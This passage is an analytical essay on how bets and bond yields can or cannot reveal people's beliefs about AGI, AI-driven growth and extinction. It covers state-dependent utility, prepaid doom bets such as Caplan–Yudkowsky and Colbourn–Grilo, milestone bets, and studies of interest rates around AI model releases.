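Savage responded by describing the prizes more fully, so that Mr Smith would choose between "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that Savage's method then requires Mr Smith to rank impossible options, such as one that gives him $50 and a successful operation even if the operation fails.

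Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed another method, which uses a person's preferences under hypothetical probabilities to find how she values money in each state. Bob might ask Ann to imagine that a fair coin decides whether AGI arrives, and to choose between $100 if it does and $10 if it doesn't. If she is indifferent, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her if AGI arrives as if it doesn't, and dividing her betting odds on AGI by 0.1 gives the odds she believes in. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, found that the 1983 theory doesn't guarantee a unique probability, because the result depends on which hypothetical probability is used, and that choice is arbitrary. A related theory, which Karni and Schmeidler first designed in 1981, does guarantee a unique probability.

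This would work for Ann, but it relies on her word. Nobody can give her a real choice in which a coin decides whether AGI arrives, so she can only say what she would choose, and people turned to bets to avoid relying on what others say about themselves. If Bob doubts what she says about p, he has little reason to believe what she says about m. And if her weight is exactly zero, her answers can show that it is zero but not how likely she thinks AGI is.

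Two other proposals are less practical here. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, designed an experiment to elicit true beliefs, but according to Tsakas it approaches them only as the payments become enormous, so experimenters would need a huge budget or imaginary money. Others have studied people who can influence the event, such as an archer betting on his own shot, but few people who bet on AGI can do much to bring it about. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that a solution is possible even without such influence.

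Tsakas's own method is the most promising, because it uses only ordinary bets. In his example a man is paralysed, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug in a trial and will otherwise get a placebo. She cares a lot whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she doesn't care which he took. We can therefore infer her real beliefs from bets about the drug that count only if he recovers, and from others that count only if he doesn't. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. These figures are consistent with the known 50% only if she gives him a 25% chance of recovery overall (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%). The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 5% (0.25 × 20%). Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she must think he has a 10% chance of recovering without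 the drug (5% / 50%).

For AGI, the side question might be whether a prediction Ann has heard came from an expert or a charlatan, a version Tsakas also describes for the husband. Her dollar weight then cancels out. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her after AGI, it loses that value whether the source was an expert or a charlatan, so the loss doesn't favour either side of a bet that pays only after AGI. But if the weight is zero, she has no reason to think carefully about such a bet. The method could therefore work for someone who expects to be ten times richer, but we would learn nothing about Soares from it.

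### The August 2026 growth bet

In mid-August 2026, three people who think AI may soon cause explosive growth made a bet with two who doubt it. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means a rebound from a recession doesn't count. By November, the economist Arnold Kling was describing a larger bet at the same odds, with Moll staking $80,000 against $20,000 from MacAskill's side, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

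The document gives the implied probability of fast growth as 20%, because at 4:1 odds someone who values money equally in both outcomes breaks even at that probability. If a dollar is worth m times as much to them with fast growth as without it, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 4m).

| Dollar weight if growth is explosive | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
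| 0.1 | 71% |

The bet suits someone on MacAskill's side if he puts the probability of fast growth above the figure for his own weight, and someone on Moll's side if he puts it below the figure for his. Both can accept the bet even if they agree on the probability. If both thought fast growth had a 30% chance, the bet would still suit a believer with a weight of 1 and a sceptic with a weight of 0.25.

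In this case they do disagree, but we know that from what Moll has written. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. This puts Moll's probability of 15% growth by 2033 well below 20%. The odds alone would be consistent with a probability of 1%, 19%, or even 40% if the weight were low enough.

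Both sides agreed to adjust the payments for consumer price inflation, so $100,000 will buy about as much at settlement as it did in August 2026. The adjustment doesn't correct for the winner being richer. If explosive growth had doubled his consumption and γ = 2, the $100,000 would do him only as much good as $25,000 would in the ordinary future. Albanie and Cohen each stand to lose $25,000, so the bet would be worth taking only if the probability of winning were above 50%.

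The weight needn't be that low, though, because the person betting on fast growth is paid as soon as the official statistics show a qualifying quarter, and one year of 15% growth doesn't double anyone's consumption. If he is consuming 15% more than he otherwise would when he wins, his weight is 0.76 (with γ = 2), and he needs a probability of only about 25%. The weight would be lower if growth had already been fast for some years, if his investments had soared, or if he was so confident of becoming rich that he had begun to spend more.

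Extinction also matters less to this bet than to a bet on AGI. The fast-growth side can win only while the US government is still publishing GDP figures, and if everyone dies before the bet settles, nobody pays. The probability to compare with the table is therefore the chance of fast growth given that the bet settles. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance of fast growth first, a 30% chance of extinction first and a 40% chance of neither by 2034, that chance is 30/70, or 43%.

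MacAskill's weight differs from those of his partners because he won't receive the money. If he wins, Moll pays the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or on reducing existential risk. If he loses, he pays Moll in cash. His weight is therefore how much he values a dollar for that work during explosive growth, compared with a dollar of his own in the ordinary future. Becoming richer doesn't lower it. If he thinks a charity could use a dollar then twice as well as he could use his own in the ordinary future, he needs to believe that explosive growth is only 11% likely. If the important decisions about AI have already been made by then, or if newly rich donors have given such charities more than they can use, his weight could be close to zero. This makes his willingness to bet harder to interpret than Albanie's or Cohen's.

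People on the sceptical side may have low weights too, which makes it easier to find a bet. Suppose Ann gives AGI 50% and Bob gives it 10%. If money keeps its value for both, she will accept anything better than 1:1 and he will offer up to 9:1. If both have a weight of 0.1, she needs at least 10:1, but he can offer up to 90:1 because he too would hardly miss the money if AGI came and he had to pay. Both would accept 30:1. A shared weight changes the odds at which they can bet, but some odds will suit them both as long as the weight isn't zero.

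If only Ann's weight is low, they can't agree on a bet, because she still needs 10:1 and Bob will offer at most 9:1. Bob will offer even less if he expects to lose his job to AGI. If his weight is 4, he can offer only 2.25:1, although he still gives AGI just a 10% chance. Long odds also require that the sceptic be able to pay. At 30:1, MacAskill's $10,000 would have required $300,000 from Moll, and the parties put no money aside to guarantee payment.

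### What refusing a bet shows

The economist Alex Tabarrok is known for saying that "a bet is a tax on bullshit". In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, he wrote that he didn't think either side of the growth bet was bluffing, and that he would side with Moll. There are good reasons to challenge people to bet on their claims, because they then have to say exactly what they expect and by when, and they lose money if they are wrong. Moll and MacAskill had to settle which GDP series to use and whether AI systems would count as part of the population, which they will not.

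A person can refuse a fair-looking bet and still mean what she says, though many people conclude otherwise. In a post excerpted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, the economist Noah Smith replied to Tabarrok that bets needn't reveal beliefs, because the risk of a bet depends on what else a person owns. Suppose a translator expects AGI to halve her consumption, so that money she receives if AGI comes has a weight of 4 (with γ = 2). Assuming that fast growth would come with AGI, she should take the fast-growth side at 4:1 as insurance, even if she gives it only a 7% chance. Accepting the bet could therefore make her seem more confident of fast growth than she is, and refusing a bet can also hide a belief.

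A refusal does put a joint limit on p and m. If Ann turns down a small bet at 4:1 and has no other reason to refuse, then m × p/(1 − p) is below 0.25. If she says p is 50%, m must be below 0.25, and if she says 90%, it must be below 0.03. Bob can then ask whether she expects a future in which money would matter so little to her.

Without such a check, a low weight could justify refusing any bet, because for any probability short of certainty and any odds, some value of m makes refusal rational. If someone claims to be 99% sure of AGI but turns down a bet on it at 1,000:1, her refusal is rational only if her weight is about 0.00001 or less. With γ = 2, abundance alone would have to raise her consumption more than 300-fold to make the weight that low, so she must be nearly certain that AGI means death, or that money will have lost its purpose for some other reason.

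The scenarios in which money still matters set a minimum for the weight m. If Ann thinks AGI, once it arrives, has a 10% chance of leaving her with half her ordinary consumption, that scenario alone adds 0.1 × 4 to her average, so m is at least 0.4. With a p of 50%, she should then accept any odds better than 2.5:1. If she warns that AI will take her job, she can't consistently refuse 4:1 on the ground that money won't matter.

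Bob can also offer better odds. If she refuses 4:1 because her weight is 0.1, she should accept 30:1, so if she refuses that too, she needs a different explanation. He can propose bets on AI progress over the next year, which would probably settle while money still has its usual value to her. Her savings are evidence as well. Soares's years without pension contributions will cost him money if he is wrong, and they are what we would expect from someone with a high probability of doom and a weight near zero. Ordinary pension contributions are weaker evidence in the other direction, because someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving still has reason to save.

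Some people refuse a bet for reasons unrelated to p or m: they dislike gambling, doubt that a stranger will pay up in 2033, or don't want the bother of drawing up a contract over $100.

Timing also matters when a person states her weight. Kokotajlo volunteered his while asking how he could bet, which is much more convincing than a weight someone first mentions when turning down a bet and lowers again whenever the odds improve.

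## Designing a bet both sides can accept

Most bets pay the winner after the event, which works well enough for some people who expect AGI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether for better or worse. The economist Bryan Caplan took the other side of the bet and published its terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

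If a dollar is equally useful to Karnofsky whatever happens, he breaks even at a probability of one in six. If instead his consumption rises and falls with world output, and γ = 2, a dollar has a weight of 1/16 after the boom and 4 after the collapse. If he thinks boom and collapse are equally likely, the average weight is about 2, and he breaks even at a 9% chance that one of them happens. If he expects only the boom, he breaks even at 76%. Extinction doesn't help him, because the terms cancel the payment if either man dies before the bet settles.

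Payment after the event therefore suits someone who fears a collapse she would survive, but not someone who, like Soares, expects to be dead by then.

### Paying the pessimist first

Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, suggested a way round this in 2012. In his example, which *Betting on bad futures* retells, Alice thinks the world will end in a year and Bob doesn't. Bob pays Alice today, and she enjoys the money for a year. If the world still exists then, she returns the money with interest, plus a penalty for being wrong. In a prepaid bet like this, the person expecting catastrophe receives money now and repays a larger sum later if it hasn't happened.

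The best-known prepaid bet began in January 2017, when Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if AI that doesn't share human aims has not ended the world before 00:00 GMT on January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface then. He also wins if somebody in control of an AGI destroys the world on purpose. Caplan remarked that he would have given the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could hardly collect if the world had ended.

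The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his own. He wanted to exploit this pattern by having Caplan bet that the world would survive, and he warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong view.

Nobody else took up the offer for years. Then, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030.

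Colbourn already had a much larger bet with Grilo, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and in return Colbourn promised to pay €20,000 to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The payment is due in January 2028 and will be adjusted for US consumer price inflation between April 2024 and December 2027. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom, while Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

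### Why a prepaid bet is a loan

Under Caplan's announcement of the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan. Financially it hardly does. Someone who receives a dollar now and repays k dollars after T years, both in today's money, pays a real interest rate of

r = k^(1/T) − 1

Each of the three bets doubles the money, but over very different periods.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive (before inflation) | Years | Real interest rate |
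|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | under 4 | 19% or more |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 21% |

Caplan himself described the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting.

Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 for 13 years at a real rate of 3%, with all repayment at the end. He would owe $147, instead of $200 on the bet. If he gave doom a 10% chance, he would expect to repay $132 on the loan and $180 on the bet. At 90%, he would expect to repay $15 and $20. The loan is cheaper at every probability of doom, whatever the dollar weight, because both debts can be collected only if the world survives.

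So accepting a prepaid bet doesn't show how likely a pessimist thinks doom is, and she may refuse one only because she can borrow at a lower rate elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson had already made this point when Yudkowsky proposed a market in which believers in an early apocalypse would receive gold each year and later pay back twice as much. Hanson replied that such bets would just reflect interest rates.

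The comparison assumes a loan with a single repayment at the end, but most lenders want instalments. At 3%, equal yearly payments on $100 over 13 years come to about $9.40 each. If the world ended just after the twelfth payment, the borrower would have paid back $113, while under the bet she would have paid nothing. Someone confident that the world will end shortly before the deadline might therefore prefer the bet, despite its higher rate.

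She also has to spend the money. If she invests it and the world ends, she has gained nothing, and if the world survives, she has to repay more than she received. Grilo cites an average real return of 5% a year on global shares since 1900. At that rate, Yudkowsky's $100 would grow to $189 by 2030, leaving him $11 short. Colbourn's €10,000 would grow to about €12,000, leaving him €8,000 short. Colbourn hoped to do better because he expected his start-up and cryptocurrency holdings to more than double in any future where people survive. But then he is betting on his investments, and an optimist about AI could have the same hope.

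Setting money aside for the repayment also defeats the purpose. To guarantee €20,000 in January 2028 with a return of 5%, Colbourn would have needed to put away about €16,700 in 2024. Since he would have received only €10,000, he would have had €6,700 less to spend before the date by which he feared everyone would be dead. Several people raised this objection with him when the bet was discussed. Setting aside more money makes the optimist more certain of repayment but reduces what the pessimist gains from being paid early.

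### Reasons to accept a prepaid bet anyway

Banks refused to lend to Colbourn, regardless of his assets, because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate could rise above 15% and he risked losing his collateral. Even so, 10% is less than half of the 21% he is paying Grilo, and the real gap is larger because the 10% includes inflation and the 21% is on top of it. One critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, told him that he could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000.

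Once a bettor has run out of cheaper credit, the probability of doom starts to matter. Suppose a dollar spent now is worth 1 to her, and she must repay k dollars, each worth m to her, if people survive. The bet is worth taking if the chance of doom is above 1 − 1/(km), which is 50% when k = 2 and m = 1. Colbourn thought he had about a 50% chance of never having to repay, so he was nearly indifferent to the bet.

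Colbourn's main reason was publicity. He wanted to show that he took his own warnings seriously, and he thought the bet would be worthwhile if it persuaded even one more person. He had offered to bet up to $250,000, and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger to someone from his own circle. A commenter complained that bets like this make betting less informative, because they look like statements of belief when the bettor is buying attention. That seems right. The amount Colbourn paid above the going rate for a loan is roughly what he was willing to pay for publicity, so we can't infer from it whether he thinks doom is 40% or 80% likely.

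He also wanted PauseAI to have the money early, because he thought a donation in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as one in 2028. This is a sound reason for wanting money now, but a loan would also provide it. Unlike a loan, the bet lets each side support a cause it cares about. Grilo, who used to give mostly to AI safety, expects the winnings to go to animal welfare. Donations also make trust easier, and Grilo said he was more confident of repayment because Colbourn's motive was altruistic.

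*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes another arrangement, in which both sides called the payments gifts. Under it, bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised to give $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Both amounts are adjusted for inflation, and each is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. The real interest rate is about 21%, similar to Grilo's.

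The bet is no longer equivalent to a loan if the pessimist owes money in only some of the futures people survive. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI that didn't share human aims and the world was not destroyed. If nobody builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. No bank offers a loan like that, so accepting it is some evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs. If he ignores interest and expects a dollar to keep its value, he should accept only if he thinks there is less than a 1% chance that such an AI is built and the world survives. But if he expects survivors to be ten times richer, and γ = 2, a repaid dollar has a weight of 0.01 and he could accept at any probability. The price therefore depends on both his beliefs and his dollar weight, as in an ordinary bet.

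### Betting on events that go with survival

A pessimist could instead bet on an event that would make survival more likely. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen suggested wagers on whether the United States will impose a moratorium on data centres before 2030, or reach a serious agreement with China on the most advanced AI. A pessimist who bets on a moratorium wins money if it passes, in a future where she expects to live, and loses money if it doesn't, in a future where she expects to die soon anyway. The person on the other side needs no view about extinction, only about whether the moratorium will pass.

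Suppose the market and Ann agree that a moratorium has a 10% chance. Ann puts the risk of doom at 20% with one and 80% without. A dollar is worth 1 to her if she survives and nothing if she doesn't. For a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes, the most she will pay is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

or 31 cents. The market charges her 10, so she has good reason to buy, even though she knows nothing about the moratorium that other traders don't.

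This works only for money she would otherwise have kept. If she would have spent the stake now, each dollar of it is worth 1 to her, so the contract is worth only 8 cents (0.1 × 0.8), less than the market price. Lermen's proposal helps a pessimist move her savings into the futures where she expects to need them, but it doesn't give her a reason to save.

In the discussion that followed, people objected that money may also be worth little after a very good outcome. A moratorium might give researchers time to make AI safe, and safe AI might then make everyone rich. If Ann thinks half of the futures she survives after a moratorium end in abundance, with a weight of 0.01, the most she will pay falls to 18 cents. That is still above the market price of 10 cents, so the bet is still a good deal. But if she also thinks half of the futures she survives without a moratorium leave her displaced, with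 a weight of 4, her limit falls to 8 cents. That is below the market price, so she should bet against the moratorium even though she hopes it happens.

For someone who wants money to reduce the danger, a dollar may be worth most when policy is neither excellent nor hopeless, because more work could still change the outcome then. One commenter admitted he would struggle to work out which side of such a bet to take. The stake also can't fund any of that work while the bet runs. And if many pessimists bought these contracts, the market price would rise above the real chance of a moratorium and mislead anyone using it as a forecast.

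### Betting on early milestones

A bet can also settle before AGI is expected to arrive. In 2022 the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, answered a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones. Four were test or competition results: above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad knowledge test; above 90% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems; above 80% on the competition-level programming problems in APPS; and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The fifth was a training run that used more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations or hardware worth $1 billion. The last two were a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that drove itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000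 miles.

They offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of these before 2026. For a 2030 deadline, they asked for 3:1 odds in their favour. Two people accepted. One staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 bet, and the other staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 bet.

Critics pointed out that someone could believe the original claim and still refuse the bet. The claim was that AGI had a more than 30% chance, but betting on AI in the 2030 bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that it would pass two milestones. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. Another complaint was that someone who bet on AI and won would make only 33% on their stake in nearly eight years, less than they could expect from an index fund.

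Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline. By then Barnett had reviewed the milestones and thought he had misjudged almost all of them. Around 80% of the MATH problems turned out to be routine exercises. A program could pass the APPS tests without being correct. He had set the driving standard without working out how far people usually drive between serious mistakes. Only the dishwashing robot still seemed about as hard as he had assumed. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the tests and looked at the MATH problems himself only after making the bet.

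After losing the bet, he still expected transformative AI to be decades away. Over about two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025. His date for AI that radically transforms human life moved only from around 2070 to 2047, because he expected regulation, war or other setbacks to cause delays. A milestone bet avoids most of the trouble with dollar weights because it settles early, but people who agree about test scores can still disagree by decades about transformative AI.

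Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, suggested a way to bet on distant questions without choosing milestones. After five years, both sides report their current odds to an intermediary, who reveals them at the same time. Either side can then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the odds they first agreed on. To keep the reports honest, each side must accept a sizeable new bet at the odds it has just stated.

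For example, suppose Ann and Bob agree on 30% for a contract worth $1,000, and five years later she reports 50% and he reports 20%. The average is 35%, five points above the agreed 30%, so Bob pays Ann $50. A commenter noticed that one side can owe money even if neither has learned anything. If Ann believed 80% all along and Bob 25%, their honest reports would average 52.5%, and Bob would owe her $225. The new bets are still on the distant event, so Ann's dollar weight will affect the odds she reports.

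### Trading effort instead of money

Kokotajlo said money would be worthless to him after the point of no return, and he wanted other people's help more than their cash. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, Kokotajlo (2020) proposed three trades with people who expected AGI later than he did. First, he would pay someone now to promise that, if they later came round to his view, they would publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform. Second, he would pay for a two-hour recorded conversation about when AGI would arrive, with the right to a second one later. Third, the other person would spend a share of their working hours for five years on projects he chose, and in return he would spend the same share of his own hours, for the rest of his life, on projects they chose.

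The swap of working hours has the same structure as a prepaid bet. Kokotajlo receives help while he thinks it can still make a difference, and he repays it later only if the world is still around. A loan wouldn't serve the same purpose, because no bank lends the time of skilled people who share his goals.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who expected AGI later, turned the swap down. He thought he would probably have 10 to 100 times less impact working on a project he wasn't excited about, and he had similar doubts about Kokotajlo's work on topics Shah picked. If Kokotajlo repaid five years of help with forty, Shah would get back eight hours for every hour he gave. But if each of those hours was a tenth as productive, the eight together would be worth only 0.8 of an hour to him. Kokotajlo accepted the criticism and thought the swap might suit people who already worked well together.

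Kokotajlo's other trades have different weaknesses. In the first, the person who has to admit that Kokotajlo was right also decides whether he was, and so has a reason to deny it. Shah was willing to accept this trade but thought he would make the admission without being paid. He priced the conversations at up to $4,000, based on $1,000 an hour, but doubted they would change what either man did. He said he would probably have the conversation for free, because people working on AI safety should understand each other's positions.

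### A checklist for the contract

Whichever design the two sides choose, they have to agree on several things before any money moves.

- Choose a date and a condition that will be hard to dispute. "Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive" is about as clear as a condition can be. The bet with Karnofsky depends on what world output really is, whatever official statistics record, and Caplan judges it himself, with three named substitutes if he can't. Clauses that cancel a bet need the same care. One person who offered to take up the 2022 milestone bet wanted it void if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. Someone then asked whether OpenAI had already done so by spending months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and he wasn't sure.

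- Adjust the payment for inflation, and say which index applies. At 3% inflation, an unadjusted $200 in 2030 would buy what $136 bought in 2017, and Caplan's real return would fall from 5.5% to 2.4% a year. He and Yudkowsky also agreed to choose another index, or ask a third party, if the official one disappeared or became unreliable.

- Allow for default. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to keep money for afterwards, so the more sincere the pessimist, the riskier the loan. Grilo reckoned that he could have earned 20% on shares over the same period, so he would come out ahead if Colbourn paid at least 60% of the debt. Instalments, as in bruce's deed, give the lender an early warning. With small sums, the likeliest problem may be that nobody remembers to settle.

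- Decide whether anyone will hold the money or take security. Colbourn offered his rental house as collateral, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Automated contracts in cryptocurrency need far more collateral than the debt, in case prices crash. The Long Now Foundation runs a service called Long Bets, which holds equal stakes from both sides and pays them to the winner's chosen charity with half of the investment income. In an example from *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, two people stake $1,000 each for ten years at a 7% return, and the charity receives $2,967. The winner could have had $1,967 for charity by investing alone, so she needs to be 66% sure of winning for an "even" bet to be worthwhile. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, wrote that the service never really caught on and suggested closing it.

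- Ask who will still be able to pay. Yudkowsky's main heir takes over his debt if the inheritance from him is worth more than $200, whereas a death cancels the payment between Caplan and Karnofsky. When a bet pays out on AGI, a sceptic who lives on his wages may have lost them by the time he has to pay.

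## What market prices can and cannot tell you

Few people have signed a contract about AGI, but many hold bonds that will repay them in 10 or 30 years. How much they will pay for a bond depends on how useful they expect the money to be when it arrives, so bond prices may reveal something about what investors expect from AI.

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used long-term real interest rates to question short timelines. They argued that these rates would be high if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone soon. Real rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

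### Why riches and extinction should both raise interest rates

The post became a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, last revised in June 2026). It covers AI that pushes world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. Both prospects give people less reason to save, and people who expect to be richer also have a reason to borrow against their future income. Fewer people then want to lend, so interest rates have to rise until enough do.

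The Ramsey rule covers both cases:

r = ρ + γg + h

This is the rule the British Treasury uses, with r as the real interest rate and ρ for impatience. In place of the Treasury's L it has h, the chance each year that money becomes worthless. (Trammell's formula used the same letter for the growth of the product range.)

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, consumption grows by 1% a year and h is zero. The real rate is then 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the real rate rises to 31%, which no advanced economy has seen. If growth stays at 1% but h is 6.7% a year, which gives an even chance of extinction within a decade, the real rate is 8.7%. The yield on a ten-year bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates until it matures. So if everyone were sure that growth would jump to 30% after seven years, the ten-year yield today would be close to 11%.

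Nobody is sure, of course, and for someone who gives each scenario a probability, the yield she needs depends on her average dollar weight. If she would accept a certain yield on a ten-year bond without AGI, the prospect of AGI changes it by about

−ln(average weight) / 10

The wage earner in the completed table had an average weight of 0.91, so she needs just under one percentage point more. If she moves the 10% she gave to displacement to shared abundance, the average falls to 0.51 and she needs about 7 points more. If she instead moves the 10% she gave to abundance to displacement, the average rises to 1.31 and she will accept 2.7 points less. Her belief about when AI will transform the economy and her fear of extinction are the same in all three cases. Chow and colleagues' argument works well for investors who expect to die or get rich, but it can fail or even reverse for investors who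 think they might lose their income.

The paper itself discusses several exceptions. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more when they might end up poor. This adds a term to the rule, −½γ² times the variance of growth. With γ = 2, raising expected growth by one point adds two points to the rate, but if investors also become so unsure that the standard deviation of growth reaches ten points, the new term cancels that increase. Fast growth would also leave the rate unchanged if people cared only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, or if new goods kept marginal utility high. In both cases, fear of extinction would still raise the rate.

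### What the record shows about growth and interest rates

The first question is whether real rates rise when people expect faster ordinary growth. Several earlier studies found little or no link, which Chow and colleagues blame on how those studies measured real rates. They subtracted a forecast based on past inflation from the yield on an ordinary bond. In September 2023, American prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected only 2.7% for the next one, so the old method would have put the real rate one percentage point too low.

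They used inflation-linked bonds instead, which repay more if prices rise, so anyone can look up their real yield. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. But the oldest series starts in 1985, and a 20-year period that begins in 2000 shares 19 years with one that begins in 2001, so there are few separate observations. The economists therefore added surveys in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation ten years ahead for 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and rose when those forecasts rose. Evidence from bursts of valuable patents, which interest rates are unlikely to have caused, was consistent with this.

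This is decent evidence that the Ramsey rule describes ordinary times, but much weaker evidence about AI. The main results exclude cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, and applying the rule to AI means extrapolating to 30% growth. Growth in these data also mostly came with rising wages, and some people expect AI to end that.

Real yields are higher than when the argument first appeared. The ten-year real yield on US inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) began 2026 at 1.94% (ConvexTrade, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026). It had reached 2.91% by December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and Lange put it at 2.95% four days later (*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year real yield rose less, from 2.63% in January (ConvexTrade, *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026) to about 2.95% on September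 24 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

If the ten-year yield had risen by 0.97 points only because investors feared or hoped that money would become worthless, they would now be giving that about a 9% higher chance over the decade. But there are more ordinary explanations. In June, Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported that technology companies had already borrowed $250 billion that year. Analysts partly blamed this spending for the rise in long-term yields, along with inflation fears and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that the rise in ten-year yields since February was mostly a rise in real rates, so inflation fears can't explain much of it. The borrowing is a better explanation, but it reflects only a belief that AI data centres will pay for themselves. Companies can believe that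 even if nobody is spending more today because they expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

### How yields moved when AI companies released new models

Many things affect the level of yields, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed when news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. The study uses bonds because a government bond's payments are fixed, whereas a share price can rise either because investors expect higher profits or because they value future money more.

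On average, long-term yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers often had the models early, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. Under the simple Ramsey argument, yields should have risen if new models make investors expect riches or extinction sooner.

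With only 30 dates, some of them days apart, chance could produce a pattern like this. To test that, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and checked how often yields changed as much around them. For ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of five to 30 years, and a window of 15 trading days on each side, changes as large as the real ones came up about 1% of the time or less. A second test kept the release dates and shifted the yields forward or back by up to 199 days. After correcting for the number of maturities tested, the probability of getting changes this large by chance was 4% in the first test and 8% in the second. For a window of 30 days on each side, the figures were 13% and 15%, which most economists would not count as significant.

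The result is clearer when the releases are grouped by how forecasts changed around them. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 but changed too little around the other 13 to distinguish from chance. Over the shorter window, the more a release moved the forecast date earlier, the more long-term yields tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS.

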